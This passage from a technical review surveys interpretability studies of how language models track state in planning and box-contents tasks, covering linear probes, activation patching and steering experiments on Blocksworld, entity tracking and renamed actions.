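The model trained on a planner's plans almost never ranked the actions correctly, yet a linear probe could separate applicable from inapplicable actions almost perfectly. Such plans contain only useful actions, so a model that fits them should give a probability near zero to both applicable but useless actions and inapplicable ones. The order among these tiny probabilities therefore means little.

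The same reasoning probably explains the middle row. After pick-up(B), put-down(B) is applicable but returns to the previous state, so it never comes next in walks without repeated states. Emami and colleagues also suspect this.

Training on random walks made the model's outputs a much better guide to which actions are applicable, but it did not make the model a better planner. On the larger problems, the model trained on plain random walks reached no goals, although between 51% and 72% of its plans contained only applicable actions. Its probabilities also no longer separated applicable from inapplicable actions, while probes on its hidden states still did. Removing repeated states from the walks helped planning about as much as training on a planner's plans, given how widely the results from the planner's plans varied between training runs.

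Emami and colleagues did not intervene on the hidden states, so nobody knows whether these models use the encoded information about which actions are applicable when they choose an action. A direct test would be to erase that information and count the inapplicable actions in the resulting plans.

### Tracking the contents of boxes

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, did carry out interventions, but on a simpler task. A text describes the contents of seven boxes, then gives up to twelve instructions to add, remove or move an object. The model must then complete a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the". In planning terms, the state consists of atoms such as in(peach, Box 1), and each instruction has fixed effects on them.

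A model could keep an up-to-date record of every box as it processes the text. To look for one, Tang and colleagues trained two kinds of linear probe on the hidden state at the final "the". The global probes predict where each of 100 objects is, choosing among the seven boxes and "not present". The local probes predict only whether each object is in the box the question is about. A third set predicts whether the text mentions the object.

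In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes stayed below 30% on the objects mentioned in the text, where guessing gives about 12%. The local probes reached nearly 90%, where guessing gives 50%. The pattern was the same in Llama-3.1-70B. However, the two tasks are not equally hard, and the 90% overstates the local probes' performance because most of the mentioned objects are not in the queried box. The local probes found 63% of the objects that were in the box, and 57% of the objects they predicted to be there were there. Probes for each box's contents so far, applied at the box number in each earlier instruction, did much worse. They found only 29% of the objects, and 13% of their positive predictions were correct.

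Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant information in parallel at the end, when it becomes clear which box matters. If the model instead worked through the changes one layer at a time after the question arrived, the box's contents before the last instruction should be easiest to decode in an earlier layer than its final contents, but they found no such order.

Probes alone can't establish this, because a full record could exist in a form that no linear probe detects, or be spread over several tokens. CodeLlama-13B is also bad at the task. Without examples in the prompt, it listed the exact contents of the box in less than a third of cases, regardless of how many instructions affected the box. Llama-3.1-70B did better, and interventions on other models suggest the same conclusion as the probes.

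Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, gave Gemma and Llama models a text with three boxes, one instruction to swap the contents of two of them, and a question about one box. Copying in the hidden states from just after a different swap had only a limited effect on the answers, mainly for the box the swap mentioned. It should have changed the answers about every box if the model had updated its whole record at the swap. Copying the hidden states at the end of the question had a stronger effect for all the boxes. The model therefore works out the effect of the swap mostly when it retrieves the answer. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to pick the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

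### How a model handles removal

Tang and colleagues also used patching to find how CodeLlama-13B handles a "put" instruction. Some attention heads find where the text links an object to the queried box and pass that position to later heads, which copy the object from there. For "remove", the model has nothing to copy and has to leave an object out.

Tang and colleagues found that the hidden states in a "remove" instruction encode that the object has been removed. Probes could decode this information at the object's word and, more accurately, at the box number. Erasing it at the object's word made the model name the removed object again, but erasing it at the box number made no difference.

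Since the mark that matters is on the object's word, it says that the object is gone but not which box it has gone from. In the original data this causes no errors, because each object is in only one box. Tang and colleagues predicted that the model would fail when the box does matter, and wrote 300 texts for each of three cases:

| Instructions | Question | Correct answer | Object wrongly left out: CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
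|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat from Box 0, when it is in Box 3 | Box 3 | Includes the hat | 84% | 49% |
| Remove the pill from Box 0, when Box 3 has a pill too | Box 3 | Includes the pill | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0 | Box 0 | Includes the peach | 62% | 1% |

In the first two cases, erasing the mark in the best single layer restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures. In the third, it did so in 24% of the failures for CodeLlama-13B, probably because the model also has to get the order of the two instructions right. This is the strongest causal evidence in these studies, because the mechanism was used to predict errors that nobody had tested for, and erasing the mark then repaired some of them.

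### Comparison with looking up the last change

Núñez-Molina and colleagues' reduction also avoids keeping a complete state. In their STRIPS Transformer, the head for an atom looks up that atom's last change only if the current action requires the atom, much as the language models gather a box's contents only when asked about that box.

A lookup of the last change would answer all three cases in the table correctly, but neither model does so reliably. For the peach, the last instruction to affect in(peach, Box 0) is the "put", so the atom is true. CodeLlama-13B often gets this wrong because its mark is attached to the peach and not to the atom, and because it does not reliably account for the order of the instructions. Llama-3.1-70B almost always gets the peach right, as a lookup would, but its errors with the hat and the pill show that it doesn't apply that rule to each atom either.

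Other tasks lead to other mechanisms. Li and colleagues trained language models to compute the order of a few objects after a series of shuffles. The last change is not enough to work out the order, because "swap the first two" moves different objects depending on the current order, like an action with conditional effects. The models learned to combine neighbouring shuffles into one, then neighbouring pairs into groups of four, and so on, so that l layers can cover 2ˡ shuffles. Some also separately computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even. Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step simulation in these models either. Tang and colleagues suspect that there was less need for their own models to combine changes because every instruction names the object it affects.

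### Renamed actions during reasoning

In Mystery Blocksworld, where unrelated words replace the usual names, a model has to work out from the prompt what each word means. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, studied this process inside QwQ-32B, an open model that writes long chains of reasoning before it answers. They used 300 puzzles with four blocks, each written with 15 different sets of names.

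QwQ-32B solved 96% of the puzzles with the usual names. With new names, its accuracy depended heavily on the words. It solved 65% with random strings, because it recognized the puzzle as Blocksworld, 47% and 48% with two sets of loosely mystical words, and only 5% when the actions were "plant", "harvest", "nurture" and "prune". Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that words that already belong together are harder to detach from their ordinary meanings. They left the random strings out of the rest of the analysis.

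An action's representation at a given point in the reasoning was the average of the hidden states over recent uses of its name, minus the average for all four actions, which left what distinguished it from the others. Early on, the representations of "attack" and "illuminate", which both stand for pick-up, had little in common. They grew more alike until about 7,000 tokens in, while those of different actions moved apart. The two also came to resemble the representation of pick-up in puzzles with the ordinary names.

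When QwQ-32B's base model processed the same reasoning texts, its representations converged almost as quickly as QwQ-32B's, so the reasoning training does not produce this convergence. The base model does not write such texts itself, so the training may mainly supply the long context in which the representations can change.

Words that appear in similar places in a text could also end up with similar hidden states without encoding any rules. To test whether the representations help solve puzzles, Kharlapenko and colleagues averaged each action's and each predicate's representation over all the sets of names, and mixed the result v into the hidden states between tokens 1,500 and 2,500 of new attempts:

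h′ = ⅔h + ⅓v

They then rescaled h′ to the length of h. These are the average changes in accuracy over 14 sets of names, with about 100 puzzles each:

| Layer | Average over all sets of names | Average within the same set |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +1.8 points | +1.6 points |
| 30 | +1.4 | +0.6 |
| 40 | +1.4 | +0.6 |
| 50 | +0.9 | +0.4 |

The largest gain for a single set of names was 11 points, but that is from the best of four layers. Three of the eight averages were statistically significant when tested one at a time (both at layer 20, and the average over all sets at layer 40), but none would be after a standard correction for testing eight. Still, all eight were positive, the average over all sets did better at every layer, and random vectors at layer 20 lowered accuracy by 0.4 points.

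Two further tests are consistent with a shared code. Subtracting the matching representations lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones, and replacing the hidden states with the shared representations worked better when each action received its own representation than when the representations were shuffled. But in a smaller experiment, inserting shuffled representations in the later layers improved accuracy about as much as inserting the right ones. The evidence for convergence is therefore much stronger than the evidence that convergence helps the model plan. Kharlapenko and colleagues also did not test whether the shared code contains particular preconditions or effects.

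### What the studies support together, and the limits of small puzzles

Probes on the fine-tuned planners could identify when Unstack(A, B) was applicable, which requires information about whether A is on B, but the probes for on(x, y) itself did poorly. Together, the studies suggest an explanation. The model may retrieve the relation between two blocks only when an action names them, as the models in the box task retrieve the contents of a box only when a question names it. A probe for on(A, B) would then fail after an action on other blocks because the model would not have retrieved that relation. The imbalance of examples could also explain the poor scores, and only an intervention could decide between the two explanations.

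Failure to decode the whole state at one token is therefore weak evidence that a model can't track the state. The model may still be able to retrieve each atom when needed, which is all that judging an action requires.

Small puzzles make it hard to tell whether the models represent general rules. Three blocks can form 22 states, four can form 125 and five can form 866, counting those with a block in the hand. These add up to 1,013, the number of different goals Emami and colleagues report for each full set of random walks in Blocksworld, so the walks had reached every possible state. Even after the sets were cut to about 22,000 plans to match the planner's data, few if any states can have been missing. New test problems combined familiar states in new ways, and a model could have learned which actions are applicable in each state separately, without anything like a lifted precondition. The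 probes' good scores with six to ten blocks are evidence against this, but the sharp drop in the models' planning performance shows that much of what they had learned did not carry over.

The study of renamed actions uses four blocks, which allow even fewer states, and most of Oh and Demberg's tests involve a single swap. These methods also need access to a model's hidden states, so all the evidence comes from open models with at most 70 billion parameters. None of it shows how Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5 keeps track of hundreds of blocks.
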